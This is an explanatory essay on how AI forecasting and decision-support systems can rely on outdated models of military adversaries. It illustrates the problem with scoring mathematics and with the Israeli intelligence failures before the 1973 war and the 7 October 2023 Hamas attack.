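# How to Tell When an AI Advisor's Model of an Adversary No Longer Fits

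## What a model of an adversary is and how it stops fitting

Military staffs and intelligence agencies now use software for some of the work of predicting what an opponent will do. An AI advisor is an AI system that forecasts or explains an opponent's behaviour for a human who decides. It bases its forecasts on an adversary model, which is a learned or written account of how that opponent behaves. The account comes from records of earlier attacks, from doctrine, or from the text on which a developer trained a language model, so it describes past behaviour. It works well enough while the opponent carries on as before. When the opponent starts to act by different rules, the model no longer fits, but the advisor can go on issuing precise forecasts based on the old behaviour.

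*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that governments and vendors propose for military decision aids into situational awareness, planning and prediction, and notes that many products do not separate these categories clearly. In 2026, NATO and the CIA gave some detail about their own use of AI. NATO (2026) announced in August that its Maven Smart System, a version of a Palantir data platform, had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency also plans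 AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgements and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking. But a key judgement often states what an opponent intends, and a machine draft of it has to rely on some account of that opponent.

Often nobody has labelled an advisor's model of an adversary as a model. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined targeting case in which the system combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. No one in the case asks for a model of the enemy, but the ranking depends on one, because a group of concealed vehicles deserves a high place only if this enemy conceals the things it values.

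### Three kinds of adversary model

A statistical forecaster learns from event data, which record the dates and locations of battles, riots and attacks. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) lists the usual inputs: conflict history, protest records, geography, socioeconomic indicators and institutional factors. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University develop one such system, VIEWS, which issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Its list for 2026 ranged from Ukraine, with 28,300 expected battle deaths, to Burkina Faso, with 1,200, and did not include Iran. By May 2026, The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) was describing an uneasy truce between America and Iran.

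One omission proves little about a system that ranks countries by expected deaths, but it fits what Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told the magazine. His team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS, and only once a conflict is under way. He considers all models unreliable at predicting the outbreak of a new conflict. This is roughly what one should expect if the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, as the chief data scientist of the conflict-monitoring group ACLED says in the same article.

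A game-playing opponent model plays the enemy and chooses its moves. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026) recommends AI-generated opponents for training officers because real adversaries constantly change and adapt. How much an artificial opponent adapts depends on the goals and penalties its designers specify. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played against ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, as Russia. The dispute was over a Russian drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. A prompt weighted Russian institutions and penalised escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, the program responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the UN and a ban on Arctic crude exports, and the attachés recognised the style.

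Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game found the program's play too steady. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate. Wolfe attributes this partly to the language model's training and partly to the prompt. In the prompt, the escalation penalty rewarded caution, and a NATO use of force raised the defence ministry's weight by only 0.1, too little to change the pattern of play. The evidence is expert opinion, with no real crisis for comparison. Still, it shows that an adversary model can fit badly from the first turn, before the opponent has changed anything.

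A language model asked for a judgement may have no separate account of the opponent. The user asks what will happen next, and the answer depends on whatever the training text and the prompt contain. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used language models this way in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, during the early stages of the 2026 Middle East war. A staff can inspect a forecaster's data or a game's penalties, but it has no comparable list of a language model's assumptions. These kinds of model also overlap, since ChatGPT supplied the moves in Wolfe's game.

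### Regimes, and four ways to stop fitting

All these models are built on the assumption that the near future will resemble some stretch of the past. A regime here means a period in which an opponent's behaviour follows stable patterns, not a government. Stable patterns can include rare and irregular events. An opponent who shells a border post in one week out of twenty, on no particular schedule, is in a regime, and so is one who never shells it. A shift is a change in the opponent's behaviour after which the patterns the adversary model learned no longer describe the opponent. The model is then out of regime.

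Forecasters respond to a shift differently depending on their design. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares several models on event counts from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and treats the escalation of October 2023 as a sharp regime change. One of the simpler models moved its forecast band up to the new level of violence. Others mostly widened their bands, so counts far above the old normal no longer stood out. A forecaster with such wide bands makes fewer glaring errors but is less useful as an alarm.

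"The model is out of date" can describe at least four problems, and the fix for one may not help with another. Suppose an advisor has learned how an opponent responds to naval patrols near a disputed reef. If *x* is the circumstances (the season, the size of the patrol, the state of negotiations) and *y* is the response (nothing, a protest, a warning shot), the advisor has learned P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each response given the circumstances.

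The circumstances may be unfamiliar, as when a patrol sails during a succession struggle in the opponent's capital and no earlier patrol did. The opponent's habits may not have changed, but the advisor has no training cases like this one and has to extrapolate. Probasco and colleagues give an example from imagery, in which a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would not necessarily work on Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The remedy starts with comparing the present inputs with those in the training cases and, if they fall outside that range, treating the forecast as a guess until closer precedents turn up.

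The model can also stop fitting because the opponent responds differently to familiar circumstances. For example, the season and the patrol are the same as last year, but the opponent fires a warning shot where it used to protest. P(*y* | *x*) itself has changed. A check on the inputs will find nothing odd, because only the responses have changed. Adding more of the old data makes the estimate worse by tying it more tightly to the old habit. The staff has to discount the old record and work from a fallback while a new record builds up. A fallback is the cautious forecast or policy that a staff uses once it no longer trusts the adversary model.

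An action never seen before causes a different problem because the list of possible responses has no entry for it. If the opponent cuts a seabed cable, the advisor had given that action no probability at all, rather than a low one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a system rewarded for agreeing with existing doctrine may do poorly against irregular tactics, which are hard to anticipate in training data, though they offer this as an illustration and not as a result from the field. Reweighting old cases cannot supply the missing possibility, so people have to add it themselves. A structured analytic technique, a written procedure that makes an analyst's assumptions, alternatives and evidence explicit, can push them to try. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), for instance, the analyst scores each piece of evidence against several explanations and favours the one that the evidence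 contradicts least, but can still choose only among explanations that somebody has thought of.

In one of the four failures, the advisor's facts may merely be out of date. Suppose the opponent moved a missile battery to the reef ten days ago, but the database still shows it on the mainland. The advisor's P(*y* | *x*) still fits, but it has the wrong input *x*. Retraining would not help; the staff needs to know how old its data is and to collect new data. This failure can be lethal because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, outdated data can pass straight into decisions to use force.

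The Israeli theorist Zvi Lanir drew a related distinction between situational surprise, a missed event within a sound understanding, and fundamental surprise, the discovery that the understanding itself was obsolete. *This Is an Every-Service Problem* (Cline, 2026) applies this distinction to space. China describes its Shijian-21 satellite as a debris remover, and American sensors can follow every manoeuvre it makes. But an arm that can grab debris can also grab a working satellite, so the assumption that weapons and non-weapons are easy to tell apart no longer holds, and no sensor reading would reveal that. Stale facts lead to situational surprise, which better collection can prevent. Changed responses and unlisted actions are more likely to produce fundamental surprise. Lanir also argued that the better a system gets at preventing situational surprise, the more exposed it may become to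 fundamental surprise. All his cases, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, involve surprise that occurred, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it holds.

### Why an opponent is not like the weather

Probasco and colleagues point out that weather forecasts are reliable for only about a week, even though forecasters have good instruments, long records and well-understood physical laws. Human decisions are more complex than the weather, less well understood and only partly observable. More importantly, an opponent watches what the other side does and changes in response.

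Iran did this in its 2025 missile exchange with Israel. According to an account quoted in The Defence Horizon Journal's *Are You REDy?*, it varied its launch sites and the timing and pattern of its attacks by trial and error, and as the war went on it fired fewer missiles with a higher rate of success. Iranian planners presumably learned something from every interception, so a working defence helped to bring about the change that weakened it. Forecasts of human behaviour, unlike weather forecasts, can also change what they predict. Scognamillo worries that predictions of unrest will tempt some governments to crack down in advance. An opponent may also conceal a shift by keeping up old routines. Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, says in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that change driven by adversaries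 and technology has accelerated in the last year. If he is right, each regime will be shorter and leave less data to learn from.

Not every surprise is a shift. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. A thousand tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but the next toss is still just as uncertain. Some of the uncertainty about an opponent is like that. Even a run of errors can mislead. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tests a forecasting method on months from 2015. The method missed violence as fighting spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and it predicted violence that did not come in northeastern Nigeria, where the armed group Boko Haram was retreating. The paper treats the retreat as a short-term trend and argues that the long-term risk there never went away. If that is right, discarding the model's estimate of the risk in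 Nigeria after a few quiet months would have been a mistake.

### What a shift does to the scores

It is hard to tell bad luck from a bad model, even with a very simple advisor. Suppose an advisor gives a 5% probability to a cross-border raid each week, and raids happen in 5% of weeks. That 5% is the base rate, or how often an event happens before anyone considers particular evidence. The advisor is well calibrated because its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration describes a collection of forecasts and can seldom be judged from one. The Economist reported that a forecasting system at the think-tank RAND gave a 20% chance that Iran's government would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. Neither outcome could by itself show whether that number was right.

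The Brier score measures forecasts against outcomes. Code each week 1 if a raid came and 0 if it did not, take the difference between that and the forecast probability, square it, and average over the weeks. Lower is better. For a constant forecast *p* and a true rate *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

When the forecast and the true rate are both 0.05, the expected score is 0.0475. If the opponent shifts so that raids come in 30% of weeks, independently from week to week, and the advisor keeps forecasting 5%, the advisor's expected score rises to 0.2725. A forecaster who knew the new rate and forecast 30% would have an expected score of 0.21.

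The gap of 0.0625 is the squared error in the probability, (0.05 − 0.30)², and it is the only part of the rise caused by the outdated model. The rest comes from the raids, which are harder to predict at a 30% rate than at 5%, even for someone who knows the rate exactly. So a worsening Brier score shows that an advisor's model is outdated only if the advisor also does worse than some other forecaster over the same weeks.

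In the first few weeks after the shift, the outdated advisor may well score better than a forecaster who knows the truth. In a week without a raid, the advisor scores 0.0025 and the forecaster scores 0.09. Seven weeks in ten still pass without a raid, so there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of four quiet weeks in a row, which would give the advisor a month of nearly perfect scores.

| Raids in four weeks | Probability at the old 5% rate | Probability at the new 30% rate | Likelihood ratio |
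|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 24.0% | 0.29 |
| One | 17.1% | 41.2% | 2.4 |
| Two or more | 1.4% | 34.8% | 25 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. In this table, it compares the new rate with the old. The most common result after the shift is a single raid, which is only weak evidence.

Suppose the staff reviews the record every four weeks and warns of a shift whenever it finds a raid. In the old regime, that rule produces between two and three false alarms (warnings when no shift has occurred) a year. If the staff waits for two raids within the same four weeks, it can expect one false alarm in about five and a half years, but it will take longer to notice a real shift. If the shift comes at the start of a review period, the average detection delay, the time between the shift and the warning, is a little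 over five weeks under the first rule and between eleven and twelve under the second. Formal change tests can do better than these rules, but with them too, fewer false alarms mean a longer delay.

Shifts have a base rate too. A staff that began with a 5% suspicion that the opponent had shifted should raise it to about 11% after one raid in four weeks, and to about 57% after two or more. Raids alone reveal a shift slowly, so it helps to look for indicators, which are observable events chosen in advance because they are more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose field hospitals near the border are ten times as likely to appear if the opponent has shifted as if it has not. One raid and one field hospital would then raise the staff's estimate from 5% to about 56%, provided that neither event makes the other more likely, whether or not the opponent has shifted.

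## How the signs were missed in 1973 and 2023

Indicators are of little use to a staff that explains each one away. Israeli intelligence officers did this before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, and again before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. In both cases the adversary model was a set of beliefs about the opponent that officers shared and wrote into their assessments, not a piece of software. Investigators have since worked out what those beliefs were and what happened to the evidence against them. Few other cases show in such detail how a model stops fitting the adversary.

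### October 1973

In 1973, Israeli officers called their model of Egypt and Syria "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, the model held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force at its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Egypt had not acquired that air power, so Military Intelligence, an army directorate and the only body that assessed the risk of war for the government, saw little danger of war.

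The first condition made sense if Egypt meant to win, but President Anwar Sadat had a smaller aim. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) explains that he wanted to force Israel to negotiate the return of the Sinai Peninsula, which did not require defeating its army. According to *7 October*, by the former senior intelligence officer Shmuel Bar (2024), Israel even had information that Egypt meant to hold the banks of the Suez Canal and wait for a ceasefire. Egypt was still weak in the air, but its leaders now drew a different conclusion from that weakness, and checking the inputs would not have revealed the change. The commission judged that the conception had "in practice become obsolete".

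In 1973, Israeli intelligence kept receiving evidence against its view that war was unlikely. A week before the war, a report described an Egyptian plan to cross the canal. The director of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, later testified that it never went to the chief of staff because it seemed illogical, according to Israel National News. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* says that a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his superior papers on Egyptian war preparations on 1 and 3 October. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an assessment that detailed the Syrian army's preparations but discounted them because Syria was weak in the air. The article also reports that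 on the afternoon of 5 October, word came that Soviet diplomats and their families were leaving Syria.

The forces along both fronts were larger than any Israel had seen there. Military Intelligence explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones. Zeira told the commission that 99% of Egyptian soldiers did not know until the last minute that they were marching to a real war. If that is even roughly right, anyone listening to the soldiers' conversations would have heard them talk about an exercise.

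The exercise explanation also had a recent success. In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the warnings more seriously and put the army on a long and costly alert, known as Blue-White. No attack came, and Zeira's standing rose. Sadat later gave inconsistent accounts of that spring. In an interview after the war, he said he had planned a May attack but postponed it because of a superpower summit. In his memoir, *In Search of Identity*, he described the preparations as a deception. If the interview is accurate, the warnings were right about Egypt's intentions and Zeira was right only about the outcome.

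Zeira had also assured the army that he could give notice of an all-out war in time for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The army built its defence plans on this promise and never worked out in detail how the regular forces would hold both fronts alone. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. In effect, Zeira had guaranteed a short detection delay that nobody had tested. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) recounts that he also declined to switch on certain "special means" of collection in Egypt because he feared the Egyptians would discover them. The commission responded in its final report that sources are worthless if nobody will use them when they are needed.

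On Friday 5 October, Military Intelligence began to lose confidence but still rated the probability of war as "low" or "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, after receiving new information, Zeira announced that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

The commission called for the removal of Zeira, his head of research Arye Shalev, and Elazar. Shalev had testified that he treated the conception flexibly and reassessed it from time to time. The commission checked this against his department's papers and found that the department's evaluations had never departed from the conception. So an analyst's sincere report that he keeps an open mind is weak evidence that he does.

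After the war, Yoel Ben Porat, a former head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, looked for raw reports that had contradicted the conception. He found that officers had judged most of them unreliable and so had not filed them. Bar heard this from Ben Porat in 1980, so it rests on one man's recollection. If it is true, the surviving files supported the conception partly because the people who believed in it had chosen what to keep, and software trained on those files would have reproduced the conception.

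### What Israel believed about Hamas

Israel tried to learn from 1973. According to Bar, the military drew up a list of war indicators for officers to check off regardless of what they thought of the enemy's logic. It also set up a unit called the Other Opinion to argue against the prevailing view. The Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services, got their own analytic departments. By October 2023, Bar writes, officers mostly ignored the indicator method, and the Other Opinion had shrunk and lost its relevance.

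The belief about Hamas was looser than the conception of 1973 because it included no stated condition that an analyst could check. Hanauer and Connell describe it as a conviction that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and would not give up the economic benefits of calm. Israeli commanders thought recent experience supported this belief. After eleven days of fighting in May 2021, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced that they had dealt Hamas a severe blow. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that IDF investigators later concluded that Hamas had come out of that war encouraged. The investigators also found that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

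In 2023, as in 1973, planners counted on a warning. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that intelligence assessments assumed Hamas would not start a war without one. Southern Command, by then responsible for the Gaza border, assumed that at worst about 70 attackers would infiltrate at two places. About 5,000 crossed. They and others killed around 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

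In the findings that Israel Hayom (2025) summarised, the Shin Bet says it never judged Hamas to be deterred and warned several times in 2023 that Israel's enemies were more motivated to attack. But it admits it thought Hamas was concentrating on stirring up violence in the West Bank.

By then Israel had Hamas's plan of attack, which the IDF called "Jericho Wall". In the 40-page version that Hanauer and Connell describe, Hamas would attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then storm bases and villages. Versions reached the Shin Bet in 2018 and 2022. In May 2022 officers briefed the commanders of Military Intelligence and Southern Command on the plan. In July the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guards the border, called such an invasion the gravest threat the army faced there. Senior officials thought Hamas couldn't carry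 it out and treated the plan as an aspiration. According to Zitun, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war.

Yaron Finkelman came close to predicting how Hamas would surprise Israel. At a General Staff meeting on 27 July 2022, when he was head of the Operations Division, he ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but the order led to nothing. He concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its preparations as a drill or if Israel mistook its heightened readiness for fear of an Israeli strike. Fourteen months later he was head of Southern Command, and on the night before the attack he accepted both explanations for Hamas's activity.

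### The people who objected

Some junior analysts thought the plan was real. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, reported that battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize villages across the border. The officer, known publicly as V, wrote, "This is a plan designed to start a war." A senior officer replied that the scenario was imaginary and asked colleagues to separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic. V wrote again in late September or early October that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". According to Bar, superiors agreed on 28 September to discuss V's findings after the holidays.

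Hanauer and Connell collect other warnings. Border sentries, most of them young women, watched Hamas fighters practise on replicas of villages, observation posts and a tank, and reported that more people were taking part. In early September, mid-ranking analysts told senior officers that recent attempts to breach the fence showed a willingness to escalate. The chief intelligence officer of Southern Command answered, "It's not going to happen." A Shin Bet source in Gaza warned that an attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur, slightly earlier than it did. The agency considered the source credible, but managers set the report aside because they expected to receive more intelligence if an attack was close.

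One IDF inquiry nevertheless concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level, had seen any sign of the attack in advance, and that the surprise was both "situational and fundamental", Lanir's two kinds. V's emails seem to contradict the first finding. In 2025 a panel of former officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the IDF's inquiries and rejected the claim that information had been lacking. According to the panel's official summary, as quoted by JNS, direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". Israel National News lists the six causes the panel gave: a mistaken conception of the threat, poor intelligence, neglect of Jericho Wall, a flawed organisational culture, a long-standing gap between threats and preparations, and bad decisions on the final night.

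These findings are not final. The panel rated only 10 of the 25 inquiries as fully professional, according to The Jewish Chronicle. *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* (Fabian) reports that the IDF had never investigated its handling of Jericho Wall. Roni Numa, the general who took on that task, said in July 2026 that Hamas's plans had lain "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, and that his team was only beginning to understand why nobody had grasped them (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) notes that by October 2026 Israel still had no state commission of inquiry like Agranat's. So the account of the last night comes mostly from organisations investigating themselves and from officers talking to reporters, and the times they give sometimes differ by half an hour or more.

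### The night of 6 October 2023

At about 9 p.m. on the night before Hamas's October 7 attack, dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza, some of them Israeli. Hamas had acquired Israeli cards so that its men could talk to each other, and broadcast, from inside Israel. The Shin Bet noticed the activity and told Military Intelligence by WhatsApp, and the news was passed to Southern Command. Officers discussed it until 11:30 and reminded each other that this happened every few weeks. More signs followed. IDF investigators counted five that night, and intelligence officers had a plausible explanation for each, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* describes four episodes that are evidently among the five.

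| Sign | How officers explained it |
|---|---|
| SIM cards switched on | This happens every few weeks |
| "Movements" within Hamas | Hamas fears an assassination, after a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting |
| More unusual activity about an hour later | Routine checks |
| A local irregularity in the rocket units | No separate explanation reported; officers said in general that similar things had happened before |

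Around midnight Finkelman and his intelligence chief considered what the SIM cards might mean, and they planned a fuller discussion for ten the next morning. The Jerusalem Post reports that they had three scenarios in mind: a minor offensive move, a drill, or a raid at a few points by dozens of fighters at most. None of these was a mass invasion, so weighing the evidence among them could not have led to the right answer.

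At about 1 a.m. the Shin Bet's southern region sent out a summary that began, "A sequence of concerning signs indicates Hamas is preparing for an attack." But it then cited signs of routine in the field and a recent understanding with Hamas, and concluded that Hamas did not want to escalate. Finkelman brought his discussion forward to 3 a.m. At 3:03 the Shin Bet warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that several Hamas brigades had activated their communication network, which, together with other signs, might point to offensive action.

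Halevi's bureau chief telephoned him at 3:20, by Ilnai's account, and said that all the intelligence officials agreed Hamas was in routine mode. Halevi wrote at the top of a page, "Do not think this is nothing." Below it he listed a landing at Zikim beach and a raid through a tunnel that the army had already found and booby-trapped. He too failed to imagine a mass invasion. He spoke to Finkelman between 3:30 and 4:30, depending on the account, and heard that everyone put the chance of an attack in the coming hours close to zero.

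The orders that followed were mostly restrictions, because commanders feared that visible preparations would show Hamas that Israel was tracking the SIM cards or convince it that Israel was about to strike. Halevi asked for another drone, small forces at the beach and the tunnel, and a forceful start to the morning, but his subordinates carried out only part of this. The Shin Bet sent a team of about a dozen to the border, enough to counter a small raid. Colonels went back to their brigades, but battalion commanders were still on leave when rockets and fighters came at 6:29.

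Some of the reassuring signs that night were genuine. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that junior Nukhba fighters kept to their usual routine because they did not yet know about the attack; the order reached them in the mosques at about 4 a.m. IDF investigators say the news spread earlier, from dozens of men to hundreds by Friday evening and thousands overnight. On either account, most of the force behaved normally for most of the evening. Rank-and-file Egyptian soldiers had done the same in 1973. When an opponent tells its men only at the last moment, they are about as likely to be calm before an attack as before an ordinary Saturday, so their calm should hardly have changed the assessment.

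Hamas had organised violent Friday riots at the border throughout the summer, but on Friday 6 October almost nothing happened there. "The border was so quiet that I had nothing to write," a duty intelligence officer told investigators. Other officers took the chance to get away for the first time in weeks, and some of those who stayed had brought their children to spend the holiday on base. The calm broke the summer's pattern, so a staff checking whether its model still fitted would have treated it as something to explain, even though the recent understanding with Hamas offered an innocent reason for it.

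### Were the earlier false alarms cancelled attacks?

The Shin Bet counted about 45 activated devices. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that agents discounted them because Hamas had activated a similar number in the same season a year earlier. In its later inquiry, the agency reported 38 activated devices during the 2022 holidays and 37 during Ramadan in 2023. No attack followed either time, but the agency has since learned that Hamas had considered attacking both times.

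Zitun, drawing on the IDF's inquiries, reports more definitely that Hamas planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, which fell within Ramadan that year, but postponed the attack so that the Nukhba could improve its readiness. On this evidence, Hamas had meant to invade during the quiet autumn of 2022 that reassured the agents in 2023.

The published findings place the earlier SIM activations in the same periods as Hamas's attack plans, but they do not show that Hamas switched on the cards because of the plans. The activations may have been steps in attacks that Hamas then called off, or Hamas may have been testing equipment or rehearsing. Officers said on the night that SIM activity recurred every few weeks, and *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) mentions an activation at Passover 2022, when no planned attack is known. If activations were that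 common, some would have coincided with the planned dates by chance. A full list of activations, with the number of cards in each, would help to settle the question. The case for cancelled attacks would be strong if 35 or more cards came on only around the planned dates, and weak if that many came on every month.

If the inference is right, both activations accompanied preparations for an attack. A database that records only whether an attack followed would show two activations and no attacks, and a forecaster trained on it would learn that activation is harmless. If the database also recorded whether Hamas was preparing to attack, the forecaster would learn that activation is a warning sign. The lack of attacks would then measure how often Hamas carried out an attack it had prepared, which could change quickly. If Hamas held back in 2022 and in spring 2023 because its men were not ready,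 each delay gave them more time to train, so the danger grew while the lack of attacks made Israel more confident.

The alert of spring 1973 raises the same difficulty. In both cases the staff recorded what the opponent did but not what it had nearly done, which came to light only after the war. In 2023 the evidence came from captured documents and interrogations. A staff cannot wait for such evidence, but it can avoid recording an alert as a "false alarm" when it knows only that no attack followed.

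### What the failing model looked like from inside

In both cases, exceptions had been accumulating for a long time. Zitun reports at least ten warning signs in the two years before October 2023. No single sign refuted the belief about Hamas, and officers dealt with each as it came in and then moved on. Nobody seems to have kept a single list of the signs and asked how many it would take to put the belief in doubt. IDF investigators thought an alert would have been likely if a single authority had seen all the information, even on the last night.

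The excuses were also largely unrelated: Jericho Wall was an aspiration, the drills were for show, the SIM cards were a test, and the movements came from fear of an assassination. Any of these could have been true. But a staff that relies on all of them assumes they are all true, which is much less likely than any one being true, and it can estimate roughly how much less likely. A sounder model would have explained several signs at once, as Jericho Wall explained the drills, the replicas and the SIM cards. In Ilnai's 2024 account, a former Military Intelligence officer compared the problem to seeing two Russian submarines off Tel Aviv. Nobody would evacuate the city, but anyone who knew of a plan for a Russian submarine attack would treat every submarine as an alarm.

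Neither unrest nor quiet at the fence changed the belief about Hamas. When crowds attacked the fence in September, the senior intelligence officer was sure that nothing larger would follow, and when the fence went quiet in October, officers relaxed. It is hard to say what Hamas could have done by then, short of attacking, to change their minds. Officers took each quiet month as further proof, although, as with the outdated raid forecast, a quiet month is quite likely even after an adversary has shifted.

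*50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) points out that Israeli leaders were at least discussing the possibility of war in the final days before the 1973 attack, whereas in 2023 they were surprised by the attack itself, as well as its scale, its location and the enemy behind it. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein that many people in Military Intelligence had warned of danger in 1973 and Zeira had ignored them, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A staff that treats disagreement among its senior analysts as a warning sign would therefore have found it in 1973 but might have missed the danger in 2023, when the objections came mainly from sergeants and sentries.

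### Signals, noise and hindsight

All of this comes from people who already knew the outcome. Roberta Wohlstetter made this problem of hindsight famous in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence of the coming attack "signals" and everything that competes with it "noise", including good evidence of attacks that never happen. American officials in 1941 could read many of Japan's secret diplomatic messages, but much of their evidence also fitted a Japanese move against Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union, or sabotage in Hawaii. It became obvious which reports mattered only after the attack.

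By that argument, the lists of missed signs from 1973 and 2023 are misleading because historians have already removed the noise. In 2023, Israeli officers were also watching Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. A few weeks before the attack, a report came in that Hezbollah was about to kill a former chief of staff, Moshe Ya'alon. Halevi's staff found it so murky that they let him sleep. They could not have known from the report itself that it was true, but a bomb then went off on Ya'alon's usual cycling route. Halevi was angry, and according to Ilnai that is why they woke him on 7 October.

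In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more predictable from the same facts than those who were not, and they were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Members of an inquiry, including Agranat's, also know the outcome.

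The usual reply to the argument that the signs were clear only in hindsight is that V separated the signal from the noise in July 2023, in writing, before the attack. This is a good reply, but it leaves out how many equally confident warnings from junior analysts proved wrong. A staff would need that number to know how far to trust such a warning, and inquiries into a disaster mostly find the warnings that came true.

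We can't tell from the 1973 and 2023 attacks how often the symptoms of a failing model also appear when the model is sound. Analysts explain away odd reports every week, usually correctly, and no commission investigates those weeks. Zeira's reasoning in May 1973 was much the same as in October, and in May his forecast was right. If exceptions and excuses are nearly as common with sound models as with failing ones, they are weak evidence of a shift, however striking they look in these two failures.

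Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article subtitled "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" that evidence of an attack is nearly always ambiguous and that every remedy has drawbacks. Analysts who warn more readily will raise more false alarms, until their readers stop believing them. People come to treat a permanent devil's advocate as a ritual. Reforms weaken as people forget the disaster. He expected modest improvement at best, and advised governments to plan for surprise. The history of Israel's Other Opinion unit fits his account well, but it doesn't show that such a unit cannot work, since Israel had largely stopped supporting it by 2023.

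Many of those responsible say the failure was avoidable. The Shin Bet's director said that his agency could have prevented the massacre had it acted differently in the preceding years and on the night, and Halevi has also called it preventable (The Jerusalem Post, *Former IDF chief of staff Halevi says Oct. 7 was 'preventable failure'*). Betts argued that some failures will happen over the long run whatever anyone does, but each one could still have been avoidable, just as a driver can expect to have an accident eventually and still be at fault for a particular one.

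A better answer to Betts is to study the attacks that did not come as a surprise. Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned where the Japanese fleet was going and the navy was waiting for it. He concluded that the failure at Pearl Harbor came from a shortage of good signals, not from noise, as Wohlstetter had argued. Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compared failures with successes, including terrorist plots that police had broken up. He found that prevention depended on precise tactical warning and on leaders willing to listen, and that broad strategic warnings seldom led to action. By that standard, 2023 was a mixed case. Jericho Wall was precise about the method of attack, but nobody in Israel knew the date, and the people on the telephone at 3:30 in the morning were not thinking about the plan.

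What people wrote down beforehand is the evidence least open to the objection of hindsight. In July 2022, Finkelman concluded that a real surprise would come with two explanations, that the enemy was holding a drill and that it was nervous. More than a year later, officers gave both explanations for the signs on the last night. Drills and nervous opponents are common, so hearing those explanations again could not have proved that an attack was coming, but Finkelman had already identified them as the ones to distrust.

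## Writing down the assumptions and what would refute them

On the last night, no one was required to doubt the two explanations that Finkelman had named. Similarly, Hanauer and Connell report that nobody ordered analysts to look for indicators that Hamas was carrying out the Jericho Wall plan. An idea about how the adversary model might be wrong helps little in a crisis unless somebody has already turned it into a list of things to look for.

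A staff with an AI advisor can draw up that list while things are calm. The staff writes down the forecast, the assumptions it depends on, and at least two rival accounts of the opponent. They choose indicators that distinguish the accounts and decide what each result will mean before any results come in. They also set a date to review the list.

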